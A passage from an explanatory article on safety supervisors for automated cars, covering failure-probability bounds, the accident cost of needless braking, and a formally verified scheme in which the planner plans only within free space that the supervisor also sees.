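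$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ is not perfect})$$

If channel A fails in one situation in 10,000 and engineers are 99% sure that channel B is perfect, the chance that both fail in a given situation is at most one in a million. This limit assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B has a fault does not depend on the situation the car is in. Rain, for example, can make both channels fail together, but it does not create the fault in B's program.

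This limit is also easier to update after retraining than a coverage figure is. The carmaker has to measure the failure rate of each new version of A, but the probability that B is perfect stays the same as long as B's task does.

Few supervisors could plausibly be perfect as a whole, because most rely on sensors with known failures, such as a lidar detector that fails in dense fog. A program that compares a trajectory with a list of obstacles could plausibly be perfect, and a formal proof is a good reason to think so. The argument therefore applies only to the supervisor's calculations, and assessing its sensors still requires statistics on shared failures.

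### The cost of braking for nothing

Raising coverage usually means intervening on weaker evidence, and some of those interventions will be mistakes. If the supervisor brakes needlessly F times per million kilometres, and each time causes a crash with probability r, the accident rate becomes

$$A = H\,(1-c)+F\,r$$

If the original car, with 100 hazards and 90% coverage, also brakes needlessly 1,000 times, and one in 500 of those events leads to a crash, it has 12 accidents, 10 from missed hazards and 2 from needless braking. A more sensitive setting that raises coverage to 95% but quadruples the needless braking results in 13 accidents, 5 from missed hazards and 8 from needless braking.

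The crash is typically a rear-end collision. Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the front one suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 6 m/s. The experiment with the five versions left out such crashes, because the supervisor could brake only when a collision was already imminent. Terrosi and colleagues point out that these crashes could make the effect of retraining worse. A driver that learns bold manoeuvres may be able to complete them safely, but a supervisor that misjudges them brakes partway through.

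BMW's developers faced the same conflict in another worked example, in which a vehicle partly blocks the lane. The calculated risk was about ten times too high, and the car's speed affected it most. The sensor channels also reacted late because they waited for a detection to persist, but removing this delay would have caused more needless braking. Instead, the developers limited the car's speed relative to the traffic in the next lane, giving the car more time to stop.

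### Planning inside the supervisor's free space

Many false alarms occur because a supervisor tends to use simpler perception than the planner, so it locates the edges of obstacles less precisely. For example, if the planner leaves half a metre beside a parked van but the supervisor overestimates the van's width by 60 centimetres, a safe trajectory fails the check.

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, let the planner know in advance where the supervisor sees room. Both channels calculate the free space around the car from their own sensor data. The supervisor sends its result to the planner, which plans only in the area that both consider free:

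$$F_{\text{merged}} = F_{\text{planner}} \cap F_{\text{supervisor}}$$

A checker then accepts the trajectory if it lies entirely inside the supervisor's free space. Any trajectory inside the merged space passes this check, so a working planner no longer proposes anything that a working supervisor would reject. In the van example, the car passes a little further out. The exchange is also safe if the supervisor's free space is wrong, because the merged space never includes anything the planner itself considers occupied.

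The researchers divided the system into three parts that fail independently: the nominal channel, the supervisor's calculation of free space, and the checker. They assumed that at most one fails at a time. The checker would need grade D. It may fail only by passing on no trajectory, in which case a backup system takes over.

They then compared a model of this system with an ideal one that never fails, using k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds in the next. They proved that while the nominal channel works, the output equals that of the ideal system unless the supervisor's free space is faulty. In that case the car gets either no trajectory or a different one that passes the check. Without the exchange, Mehmed and colleagues could prove a similar result only by assuming what they wanted to achieve,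 that the checker accepts every trajectory from a working planner. An expert built the model and carried out the proof in less than a month, and the computer verified it in seconds.

The model contains no roads or distances, and it assumes that two working channels always leave enough common space for a trajectory, which may not be true on a real street. Suppose the gap between a van and the kerb is 2.6 metres, the car is 1.9 metres wide, and the supervisor adds a margin of 40 centimetres on each side. The remaining 1.8 metres are too narrow, so the planner stops the car. The checker has rejected nothing, but the passengers are waiting behind a van they could have passed. A planned stop is at least less dangerous than sudden braking.

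Under the model, a supervisor that mistakes snow for a wall is faulty, and the proof allows the car to lose its trajectory in that case. The exchange therefore removes false alarms caused by differences in precision, but not those caused by wrong detections. The researchers also exclude missed hazards, which they leave to diverse designs, ASIL decomposition and certification. If heavy rain hides the van from both channels, the merged space includes the area the van occupies, and the checker accepts the trajectory. The proof assumes a single failure and so excludes this case, which can still occur on the road.
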